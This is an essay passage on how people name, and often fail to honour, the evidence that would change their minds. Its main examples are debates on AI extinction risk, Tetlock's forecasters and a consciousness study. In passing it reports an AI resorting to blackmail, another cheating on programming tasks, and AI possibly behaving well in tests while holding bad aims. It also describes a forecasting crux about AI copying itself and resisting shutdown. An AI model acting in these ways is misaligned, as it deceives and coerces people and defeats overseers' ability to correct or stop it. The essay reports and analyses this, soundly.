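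This request is precise, and anyone can tell whether someone has met it. But it is a request for evidence about the worriers, who could all be insincere and still be right about AI. Whether they buy the options may not be good evidence about them either. Suppose a set of these options costs $1 and pays $20 if the market crashes, so that it breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash. A worrier gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks the market would crash early enough for the payout to be useful in a quarter of those cases. If there is no catastrophe, she expects AI to make companies so profitable that the chance of a crash is only 2%. Her total chance of a useful payout is 4.3%, so the options lose money on average. If she thought half of all catastrophes would give investors useful warning, the total would be 6.8%, and she should buy.

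So the disagreement is about warning, and Cowen may be right about it. Insurance can also be worth buying at slightly worse than even odds, because money is more useful in a crash. But money is less useful to people who expect to die soon afterwards.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might also kill everyone, and for an investor the transformation matters more. They are betting against the view that AI is a bubble.

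*AGI and the EMH* makes a similar point with a model. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. In the standard formula, the interest rate after inflation is roughly people's impatience, plus the yearly chance of human extinction, plus a term for economic growth. With 1% impatience, no extinction risk and 2% growth, the rate might be 3%. If everyone expected AI to bring 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. If they expected a 5% yearly chance of extinction instead, it would be 8%. In both cases, the rate would be higher because people would see less need to save.

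Low long-term interest rates would be evidence that investors expect neither safe nor unsafe transformative AI. The post concludes that either such AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the market is badly wrong. Because both outcomes push rates up, interest rates are a good observation to name when arguing about whether AI will be a big deal, but of little use when arguing about whether it will be safe.

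Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the most careful of the requests in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That book, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs trained by current methods will end up with alien aims and kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his co-authors asked for an evidence-backed theory that makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems. They said it would be unreasonable to ask for direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence that already exists.

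This rules out much less than Owen's rule does, and it tells supporters of the theory what kind of evidence to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares did list examples, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues replied that people do these things, so the examples fit a theory of human-like aims better than a theory of alien ones. They also said that most AIs behave well nearly all the time.

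Yudkowsky and Soares answer the last point by saying that companies train AIs over and over to seem friendly, so friendliness tells us little. This is a fair reply. Suppose an AI with bad aims would behave well in 95% of tests, and one with good aims in 99.9%. Good behaviour in a test then multiplies the odds that the AI has bad aims by about 0.95, which barely changes them, while bad behaviour multiplies them by 50. But a good result should still make Yudkowsky and Soares slightly less confident that the AI has bad aims, and they should be able to say what they would count as a bad result before they see it. Barnett and his co-authors should do the same. They could say now which behaviour in a weaker AI would strike them as alien, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about whether blackmail counts.

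Several commenters thought the article asked for the wrong thing, because dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs are very capable. One wrote that "logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". If a person can think of how an AI could behave well in training so that it gets its way later, a cleverer AI might think of it too.

The commenter is right that an argument can be evidence. One argument moved Owen from 20% towards 63%, but only because he already accepted its premises. A critic who rejects a premise has no such reason to change their estimate, and these critics reject two. They think evolution is a poor guide to training AI, because evolution can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts every connection directly. They also deny that people will get only one chance. They say AIs will pass through a middle stage in which they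 are strong enough to resist control sometimes but not always, and engineers will find and fix the problems then.

Someone could use that last claim to state what evidence should make each side less sure of its view. If engineers fix a fault in the middle-stage AIs and the fix still works in the next, stronger generation, Yudkowsky and Soares should be less sure. If the fault keeps coming back in forms that are harder to detect, Barnett and his co-authors should be less sure.

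## Whether people change their minds when the evidence they named arrives

The gap Megan named has appeared, but her friend can't make her move to 50%. Asking for conditions would do little good if people regularly found reasons not to honour them. Researchers have followed political experts and neuroscientists who committed to predictions beforehand, and many changed their views less than those predictions implied. People who had lost a bet changed their minds most clearly.

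### Tetlock's political experts

Starting in the 1980s, Philip Tetlock collected over 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting on politics or economics. The forecasts covered subjects such as the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

In part of his research, Tetlock asked experts how sure they were of their own understanding of a situation, compared with the most influential rival view. He also asked how likely each outcome was if their own view was right, and if the rival view was. Carys used the same kinds of numbers for the speed limit. From them, he could use Bayes' rule to work out how much each expert's confidence should change after any outcome. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked the experts again how sure they were.

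Suppose that in 1988 a Soviet specialist is 80% sure that hardliners have a firm grip on the country. She gives far-reaching reform within five years a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rivals are. When the reforms come, her odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or from 80% to 57%.

Tetlock's experts usually moved less than this, and how much less depended on how they thought. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's labels of *hedgehogs*, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and *foxes*, who know many smaller things and distrust grand theories. When events favoured the rival view, foxes moved about 59% of the amount their own numbers implied, and hedgehogs about 19%. An average fox in the Soviet specialist's position would end up at about 67%, and an average hedgehog at 76%. In two of the exercises, the hedgehogs became slightly more confident in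 the view that had just done badly.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that many of the experts probably answered off the top of their heads, with nothing serious at stake. Careless guessing could explain part of the shortfall, but it can't explain why some people moved the wrong way. If the specialist guessed 20% and 60% carelessly, and would have said 30% and 50% after more thought, she should fall only to 71%, and Tetlock would wrongly count her as stubborn for stopping there.

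Tetlock also recorded how experts defended forecasts that had failed. Some said that a condition of the forecast had not been met, or that something from outside politics had intervened. Others said that they had been nearly right. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Others said that they were wrong only about the timing, that politics is too unpredictable for any forecast to count, or that unlikely things sometimes happen. Some said that they had made the right mistake, because it was better to overestimate the Soviet threat than to underestimate it.

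Any of these defences can be true. The Quebec vote was close, and an outcome with a 20% chance should happen a fifth of the time. But experts used the defences much more when their forecasts had failed than when they had come true. Hardly anyone whose forecast came true said it had nearly failed. If a near miss is a reason for experts who were wrong to change their minds less, it is also a reason for those who were right to gain less confidence. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, as Fischhoff's work on hindsight would predict.

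Tetlock saw the same thing among political advisers in the 1980s. According to *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), a summary of one of his talks, liberals were sure Reagan was a dangerous idiot and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Both groups were wrong, and both found ways to explain it.

A carefully worded condition can rule out some of the defences. If it includes a date, people can't answer "not yet" once that date has passed. The specialist could also have said in 1988 what would count as nearly right, and how much difference that would make. Tetlock's experts had given probabilities for the outcomes but hadn't said which excuses they would accept from themselves.

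### Two theories of consciousness

The experts in Tetlock's study each made a private commitment to a researcher. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree on the predictions before seeing the results, so each side's opponents also know what it predicted. The Cogitate Consortium ran one of the largest, testing two theories about what happens in the brain when someone is conscious of something, and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

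According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, which the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene did much to develop, we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it to many other regions. In *integrated information theory*, which began with the Italian neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect the relevant activity to be mainly at the back of the brain.

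Supporters of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on what each theory predicted and preregistered the predictions. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and asked them to watch for particular targets. Some participants lay in scanners that track blood flow, others sat under sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic field, and a third group were patients who already had electrodes in their brains because of their epilepsy.

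| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what someone is seeing? | The front of the brain as well as the back | The back, with nothing gained by adding the front | The kind of picture in both places, but the way it faced only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | As long as the picture stays | At the back, as long as the picture. At the front, a burst at the start but almost nothing at the end |
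| Which areas act in step? | The front and the visual areas, briefly | Areas within the back, for as long as the picture stays | Some links between front and visual areas, but no lasting ones within the back |

Each theory made some correct predictions but failed on an important one. Integrated information theory says that connections between brain areas determine what we experience, so its supporters needed to find lasting connections at the back of the brain. Supporters of the workspace theory needed to find a burst of brain activity when the picture disappeared, because its disappearance changes what the viewer is conscious of.

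Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory stressed the predictions that had succeeded, and argued that too few of the patients' electrodes were in the right places to detect the missing links. Dehaene's side argued that participants had no reason to notice the moment a picture vanished, so they might not have been conscious of it.

These explanations are respectable, but they are also the kind that Tetlock's experts gave. The strength of the electrode argument depends on numbers that nobody stated. Suppose a supporter was 80% sure of integrated information theory, and thought the lasting links had a 90% chance of appearing if the theory was true and a 50% chance if it wasn't. If the links weren't found, her confidence should fall to 44%. But if she had said beforehand that the electrodes had a 40% chance of missing the links even if they were there, it should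 fall only to 72%. Both sides knew what equipment the laboratories would use, so they could have argued about the chance of a miss before the experiment.

The theorists in Cogitate had agreed what would count against their theories but not how much, so Cogitate can't show whether they changed their minds too little, as Tetlock could show for his experts. But their predictions were in print, so nobody could claim afterwards that their theory had predicted the results all along, which ordinary research rarely prevents.

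In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained that journalists had presented it as a leading theory supported by the experiment, although the predictions the experiment tested didn't depend on the theory's central claims. If they are right, the theory's supporters had named evidence that could never have counted much against it.

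In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a participant in the dispute who later became a prominent supporter of integrated information theory, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that within 25 years researchers would find a clear pattern of brain activity behind consciousness. In June 2023, at the meeting where the consortium presented its first results, Koch conceded and gave Chalmers a case of wine. The bet was about the field's progress, so losing it did not require him to give up his theory.

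### Forecasters and AI specialists

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited 22 people. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists, and the eleven sceptics included nine *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

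Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online and on video calls, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because the release of GPT-4 had made policymakers and the public pay more attention to the risk.

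This may not be stubbornness, though it looks like it on both sides. Most of the concerned participants had probably met the sceptics' arguments before, and hearing a familiar argument again shouldn't move you much. The sceptics are harder to excuse, but they weren't ignoring the subject, and some of them said their own estimates were worryingly high.

The participants also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would make them more concerned. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because AI would have advanced for years without showing them.

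Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. For the pair of participants they used as typical, the gap would fall from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics are so hard to move because someone at 0.12% would need a finding with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. Four independent findings as strong as Carys's ten-point gap would be enough, but the sceptics thought dramatic findings were unlikely before 2030.

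The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers can make AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power and do harm. The speed of progress in many AI abilities and the effect of AI on the economy were poor cruxes, though people often argue about them. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

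When the institute asked about the next thousand years and about a wider range of disasters, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. That will be hard to settle soon, because events up to 2030 are only weak evidence about 2450.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found an ambiguity in the METR crux, which requires that an AI be able to resist being deactivated outside a controlled environment. The reader asked whether the AI could meet this criterion by renting space from several cloud companies and starting a new copy whenever someone deleted one, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing centres, which is much harder. If that isn't settled before 2030, Tetlock's clairvoyant would have to ask which one people meant, and each group would have a reason to prefer a different answer.

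The conditional trees study produced 75 questions from interviews with specialists, and eight forecasters scored a selection of them. The Forecasting Research Institute compared these with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, using a scale where 100% means learning the final answer itself. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were about nine times as informative on average, and the best scored 3.6%. A question with a 2050 date scored highest overall, at 6.3%. It asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. No platform question scored above 0.3%.

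A usable condition can need a lot of detail. The question that scored 3.6% was whether AI systems would take away people's rights or property on a large scale, and it listed what would count, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The method works better than picking popular questions, but it took more than twenty interviews, and an event worth only 6% of the final answer leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

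Both studies are now more than three years old, and the institute has checked some of the short-term forecasts from the larger tournament that came before them. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI would earn a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute also found little relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they saw.

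This makes it harder to know what to do in 2030, when most of the named evidence will have arrived. Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked how much, if at all, people should trust the group that proves right about AI in 2030 when it makes claims about 2100. Neither group could expect the other to defer entirely. But people who gave events low probabilities, and then saw several of them happen, should at least widen their estimates of what AI might do next.

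Nobody yet knows whether the 22 participants will change their minds as they said they would. In 2023 they said what evidence would change their minds and heard arguments, but there has not been time for that evidence to arrive. Someone should ask them again in 2030 and show them their old answers, as Tetlock did with the experts he studied.

### Whether language models know their own cruxes

Interviewing people about what would change their minds is slow, so researchers would like AI to do some of the work. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, he put conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that a party will win an election, while a conditional forecast gives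 how much a win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Assessing evidence that someone says would change their mind requires a conditional forecast.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, University of Chicago, October 2026) tested something close to this by asking language models what their own forecasts would depend on. For each of 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, a model forecast the winner nine times, reading a different combination of scouting reports each time. The researchers compared the nine answers in pairs and listed as cruxes the factual questions on which the two answers disagreed.

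Before that, the same model had predicted the cruxes from all the reports. For the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, it predicted that the crux would be whether free throws would decide the result. But the forecasts had differed on other points, including whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers (made the other team lose the ball 23 times) in an earlier game.

To measure the overlap, the researchers mixed 25 predicted cruxes with 25 actual ones, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted how many groups contained both kinds. Then they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" at random and counted again. The overlap was lower with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The same was true for three other families of models, and for 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether an airline would go bankrupt. Reading a single finished forecast helped,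 but it missed many cruxes.

A score below the shuffled figure means that the two lists contain different sorts of question, not that the model would have done better by guessing. Shuffling shows what the overlap would be if both lists came from the same pool of questions. The predicted cruxes look like the ones any basketball fan would name, while the actual ones were details from particular reports.

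Reber and colleagues also mention CruxBench, a 2026 benchmark in which a model names a question that matters to a prediction market and is scored on how far the market price moves when the answer arrives. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, and a baseline that picked the moment at random scored 0.007. A *bit* is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so both scores are tiny. If the benchmark uses the usual measure of the information in a change of probability, the scores correspond to moves of about seven and five percentage points for a market at 50%.

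People may not know their own cruxes either, and there is better evidence for this than anything about language models. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of shoppers and the pair on the far left by 12%. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

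But that shows only that people miss some causes of their choices. They may still be able to say which facts matter to a considered opinion. The Chicago study is even less relevant to the question. It defines a crux as something on which a model's forecasts disagree. If all nine forecasts assume that an airline has plenty of cash, cash isn't a crux, even though news that it had run out would change every one of them. "I'd expect a bankruptcy if they ran out of cash" would therefore count as a miss in the study, though it is a good condition to state. The models were also mostly small, and on the Metaculus questions they had to predict the cruxes without the web searches used for the forecasts.

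When asked in advance what would change their minds, most of us probably name the general factors that everybody mentions, as the models did. The study suggests that Carys's friend could ask several people who oppose the speed limit to explain their reasons separately, and look for facts they differ on. In the basketball games, five of the nine forecasts were enough to find 61% of the cruxes, so he might not need to ask many people.

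### An economist loses a bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thought that people were exaggerating what AI could do. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. He then made an even-odds bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029.

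Two months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and got an A. Caplan published the result himself. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had raised false alarms for decades but were right about GPT-4.

He could use few of the defences that Tetlock recorded. He had written and marked the exam himself, so he couldn't say that the test was unfair or that someone else had marked it generously. The A came almost six years before his deadline, so he couldn't blame the timing. He was also proud of having won a long series of public bets, so he had more to lose by disputing the result than by paying.

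The claim was narrow as well. Caplan had to give up a view about what AI could do in an exam, which is easier than giving up a theory that you have spent your career on. Doing so didn't commit him to any view about the dangers of AI. In 2017 he had bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't destroy the world by 2030. Since nobody can collect after the end of the world, Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan wins.

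The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted a mistake about AI without having made a bet. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says in his own defence that Yudkowsky had expected a revolutionary discovery, not the scaling up of neural networks that happened, and that hardly anyone else had foreseen it either. These are good points, similar to those Tetlock's experts made, but Aaronson put them under a title that says he was wrong.

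### Alexander and Pinker

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had called most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity preposterous. He declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), because he thought debates reward clever insults and audiences judge truth poorly. He agreed with Alexander that bets are valuable, but asked whether they should be about "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

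Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), reviews Pinker's own predictions, starting in 2019, when he says Pinker first doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 the two had argued about a question that GPT-3 got wrong: if there are two trophies on a table and you add another, how many are there? According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Pinker guessed that bigger models wouldn't fix such failures. GPT-4 could answer the question, and by 2026, Alexander notes, a model at OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

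In February 2023, Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. As an example of its weakness, he said it couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Alexander thinks Pinker is by now "just being stubborn".

Alexander is right about the forecasts. Whether Pinker broke a promise is less clear, since he hadn't said what he would conclude if they failed, or given a date or a measure of progress. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes another remark from the same interview, that we will "probably always" have devices that beat humans at some challenges and not at others. This would be difficult to refute, because one challenge that people still win would be enough to make it true.

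These failures don't affect every part of Pinker's view of extinction. Someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that a very capable AI wouldn't want to kill anybody. For example, the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected powerful AI by 2100 and still put the risk at about 0.1%.

The failures should weaken one of Pinker's arguments, though. He says that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, each good at some problems, and not a single quantity that can keep increasing. If so, it would be surprising for one model after another to improve at nearly everything. Alexander points out that the AI systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training. Pinker might have a good explanation, but this result is less likely if his theory is true, so he should be less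 sure of the theory than he was in 2022.

Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), challenges Alexander in turn. It opens with *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year when it was published in April 2025, and that 2027 was about six weeks away when he wrote.

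Pinker was right to hold Alexander to a date, but this date is a weak test. The killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, and the authors' median dates were later than 2027, as he says himself. Suppose that, on one view, the decisive breakthrough had a 25% chance of coming in 2027, more than in any other year, and that on a rival view it had a 1% chance. If 2027 passes without it, someone undecided between the two should lower their confidence in the first view only from 50% to 43%. If the chance of a breakthrough by the end of 2030 was 80% on the first view and 5% on the rival, its absence by then should lower that person's confidence from 50% to 17%. Alexander could publish numbers like these for his own view now.

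Pinker also dislikes Alexander's probabilities of extinction, which range from about one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling them "moods with decimal points". That criticism is fair if the person giving the number can't say what would raise or lower it. But the same test applies to the word "preposterous", which is just as much an estimate.

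Robbins noticed that the two men agree on a good deal, including that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. On 27 November Pinker was still arguing against the doom scenarios on a podcast. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced the episode by saying that Pinker thinks the arguments "deserve a lot more scrutiny".

Pinker and Alexander both like bets, so they could borrow from Caplan. Pinker could write problems that he thinks no single AI will solve, from fields as far apart as he likes, and mark the answers himself. Alexander could name behaviour he expects from badly aligned systems over the next two years, and say how far his estimate would fall if careful testers didn't find it. Each could then say publicly what he would concede if he lost.

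## Experts who declined to name conditions, and their reasons

When asked what would change their minds, some experts have refused to answer or said nothing. Some had good reasons, but even they could usually have told their listeners more.

### Nothing could change it

On 4 February 2014 Ken Ham, who runs the Christian ministry Answers in Genesis, debated the television science presenter Bill Nye at the Creation Museum in Petersburg, Kentucky. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, the question was "Is Creation A Viable Model of Origins?" Ham believes God made the world in six days, about 6,000 years ago.

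When Bill Nye debated Ken Ham, an audience member asked what, if anything, would change their minds. According to Salon's *Bill Nye on creationism* (2014), Ham answered, "I'm a Christian." Andrei's *Bill Nye debates Ken Ham* (2014) reports that Ham said nobody would ever convince him the word of God is untrue. Nye said a single piece of evidence would change his mind "immediately", such as a finding that the universe isn't expanding, or that rock layers can form in only 4,000 years.

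Nye's answer was much better than Ham's, but he promised too much. If an astronomer announced that the universe isn't expanding, Nye would surely suspect the measurements first. A universe that isn't expanding could also be billions of years old, so the finding would do little to support Ham's position. The rock layers are a better example, but "immediately" is still too strong. Someone who thinks the odds against a young earth are a billion to one should still think they are a million to one after a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in its favour.

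Ham seems to be completely certain that the Bible is true, so no evidence could change his mind about that. Nature World News (2014) quotes him as saying of the Bible, "I admit that's where I start from." But the debate was about the origin of the earth, and plenty of Christians who believe that the Bible is the word of God also believe that the earth is billions of years old, because they read the "days" of Genesis differently. Ham could therefore have held his belief in the Bible fixed and still said what would change his reading of it, for example evidence about how ancient Hebrew writers used the word for "day". He did say during the debate that creationists' models of how Noah's flood happened can change, though not their belief that it happened.

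### Values and definitions

Sometimes no evidence could settle a disagreement. In an exchange with Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*, the psychologist Lee Jussim recalled researchers who had argued that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because, once in power, they preserved the status quo by holding on to it. Jussim thinks this is absurd, but points out that no study could refute it, because it follows from what the researchers meant by "conservative".

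So the researchers could fairly say, as Popper could have said to Lakatos, that no observation would change their minds. But they might give up their definition if it meant calling every ruler who stays in office a conservative.

Values are similar. People who oppose the death penalty because they think it is wrong for a state to kill don't need to say which murder statistics would change their minds. But if they also argue that executions don't deter murder, they should be able to say what would change their minds about that, and admit that they would oppose the death penalty anyway. Owen may oppose the 20mph limit because he dislikes governments telling him how to drive. If so, the casualty figures his friend is collecting won't change his mind, and it would have been kind of Owen to say so earlier.

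### Silence at a conference

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, was very far off. During the questions, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

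After a silence, two panellists answered, sounding less sure than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named *Winograd schemas*, puzzles in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Programs were then getting 50 or 60% of these right, and the panellist felt confident that they wouldn't reach 80 or 90% within two years.

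A few months later a program reached about 70%, but both answers held up. Programs didn't pass 90% on Winograd schemas until 2019, less than a year after the two years ran out, and no robot was reliably emptying dishwashers by then.

Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel had no real model of future progress. He argued that if they could say what would be impossible in ten years, they should have had much weaker claims about the next two years ready. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance of it within 44 years, while those asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, gave 121 years. A reader suggested that some of the gap arose because the second group had just answered questions about several particular occupations,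 and may have felt that automating every occupation had to come later.

The panel deserves some defence, because Yudkowsky's question is hard to answer on the spot. To find the *least* impressive feat, you have to search through everything AI can't do and pick the easiest. "Very confident" might mean 90% or 99%. A panellist also gains little by being right and looks foolish if wrong. If ten panellists had each named a feat with 95% confidence, there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one prediction was wrong, and people would have remembered that one. Naming a feat can also make it happen sooner. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, was at the conference, and Yudkowsky notes that anyone who named something too easy could expect DeepMind to do it.

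A panellist can also have a sensible view of the long run without a two-year answer ready. Suppose she thinks AGI needs ten more breakthroughs, which come at random about once every four years. She should be 97% sure that AGI is more than twenty years away. But there is a 39% chance of at least one breakthrough in the next two years, and she may not know which problems it will solve.

Given an afternoon, though, she could use the same model to answer Yudkowsky by looking for a feat that needs three of the breakthroughs, because the chance of getting three in two years is only 1.4%. So needing time is a good reason to delay an answer, but not to refuse one. A reader of the essay suggested putting the question in surveys of AI researchers, who could then think about it in private.

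### Turning down a joint test

Inviting scientists to an adversarial collaboration is another way of asking what would change their minds, and those who decline avoid promising to be open to changing them. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, one of the leaders of the Cogitate study of consciousness, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation that the two sides agree beforehand to be willing to change their minds if the results go against them.

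Nobody seems to have counted how many experts decline to name conditions. Cory Clark, a behavioural scientist, founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania with Tetlock. In *Keep your enemies close*, they and their co-authors wrote that researchers are "often initially reluctant to participate" in adversarial collaborations.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, found only 18 adversarial collaborations, going back to 1988, one of which had broken down. They wrote to all 87 people involved and heard from 29, none of whom had abandoned a collaboration. About a third of the 29 reported that beliefs had changed, a quarter said they hadn't, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured the other side. Isch and colleagues suggest that scientists who suspect their theory won't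 survive a test may be the most hesitant to join a collaboration.

One participant thought the question about changing beliefs was "the wrong question to ask" because scientists' priors "are not relevant for science". The objection has some merit, since whether a theory is true doesn't depend on who believes it, and other scientists can judge the published results without waiting for anyone to recant. But the public often relies on scientists' confidence because it can't judge the results itself. Participants who dislike talking about their own beliefs can still say what their theory predicts and how badly a failed prediction would damage it.

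Most reasons for declining are more practical. Ferguson, a psychologist, told Clark that scholars in some fields have worked hard to destroy each other, and won't want to spend several years under the constant stress of working together. They also fear humiliation. Some may think their opponents are morally wrong, and that a joint study could lead to the wrong policy. Clark, Jussim and two colleagues add in *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) that participants have to give up some control over their methods, and may have built their careers on their past claims.

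A scientist can reasonably refuse to spend three years in meetings with someone who has been rude about her in print. But she can still spend an afternoon writing down which result would count against her theory, and let someone else run the study. Declining also carries a risk, because, as Clark and her co-authors point out, someone with less at stake may take her place and defend her claims less diligently.

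Joining a collaboration with an opponent is easier for people whose claims are narrow. Jussim had found that many stereotypes about groups are surprisingly accurate. McCrae, a researcher whose team had found national stereotypes to be completely inaccurate, invited him to work together, and they produced three papers. They found in two of them that stereotypes about age and sex were highly accurate, and in the third that national stereotypes were, again, almost completely inaccurate. Jussim had never claimed that all stereotypes are accurate, so the third paper did little to weaken his position.

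Both sides can also turn out to be partly right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported in 2010 that happiness stops rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. When they studied the question together, they found that happiness levels off, but only among the least happy 20% of people.

Some invitations succeed on a later attempt. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair, for example, black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Psychologists have argued for years about whether people's scores predict how they treat others. Tetlock, a critic of the test, once proposed a joint study in which he and the test's defenders would say in advance how much each result would change their probabilities, but the negotiations reportedly broke down. A different team eventually ran an adversarial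 collaboration on the subject, and Tetlock co-wrote the resulting paper, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White*.

Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critical blog post, puts the effect at about 0.16, meaning that people who are one standard deviation more biased on the hidden attitude the tests are meant to measure would be 0.16 standard deviations more discriminatory in their behaviour. The post calls this small, and adds that raw test scores predict behaviour even less well. A defender of the test could reply that the effect still exists. If each side had said beforehand how large an effect it expected, readers could tell who should change their mind.

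### Answers that people would take too seriously

When Thorstad modelled the value of preventing extinction, he left out the possibility of AI ending the dangerous period. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he explained why he won't speculate about that possibility.

Thorstad thinks a forecast is determined by the truth, random noise, and the biases of the forecaster and the forecaster's community. For speculative questions about the far future, he thinks the truth has little influence, while noise and bias have a lot. A rational listener would therefore almost completely discount his forecast. He is quite confident that real listeners wouldn't. They would assume he was speaking from evidence, and change their minds when they shouldn't.

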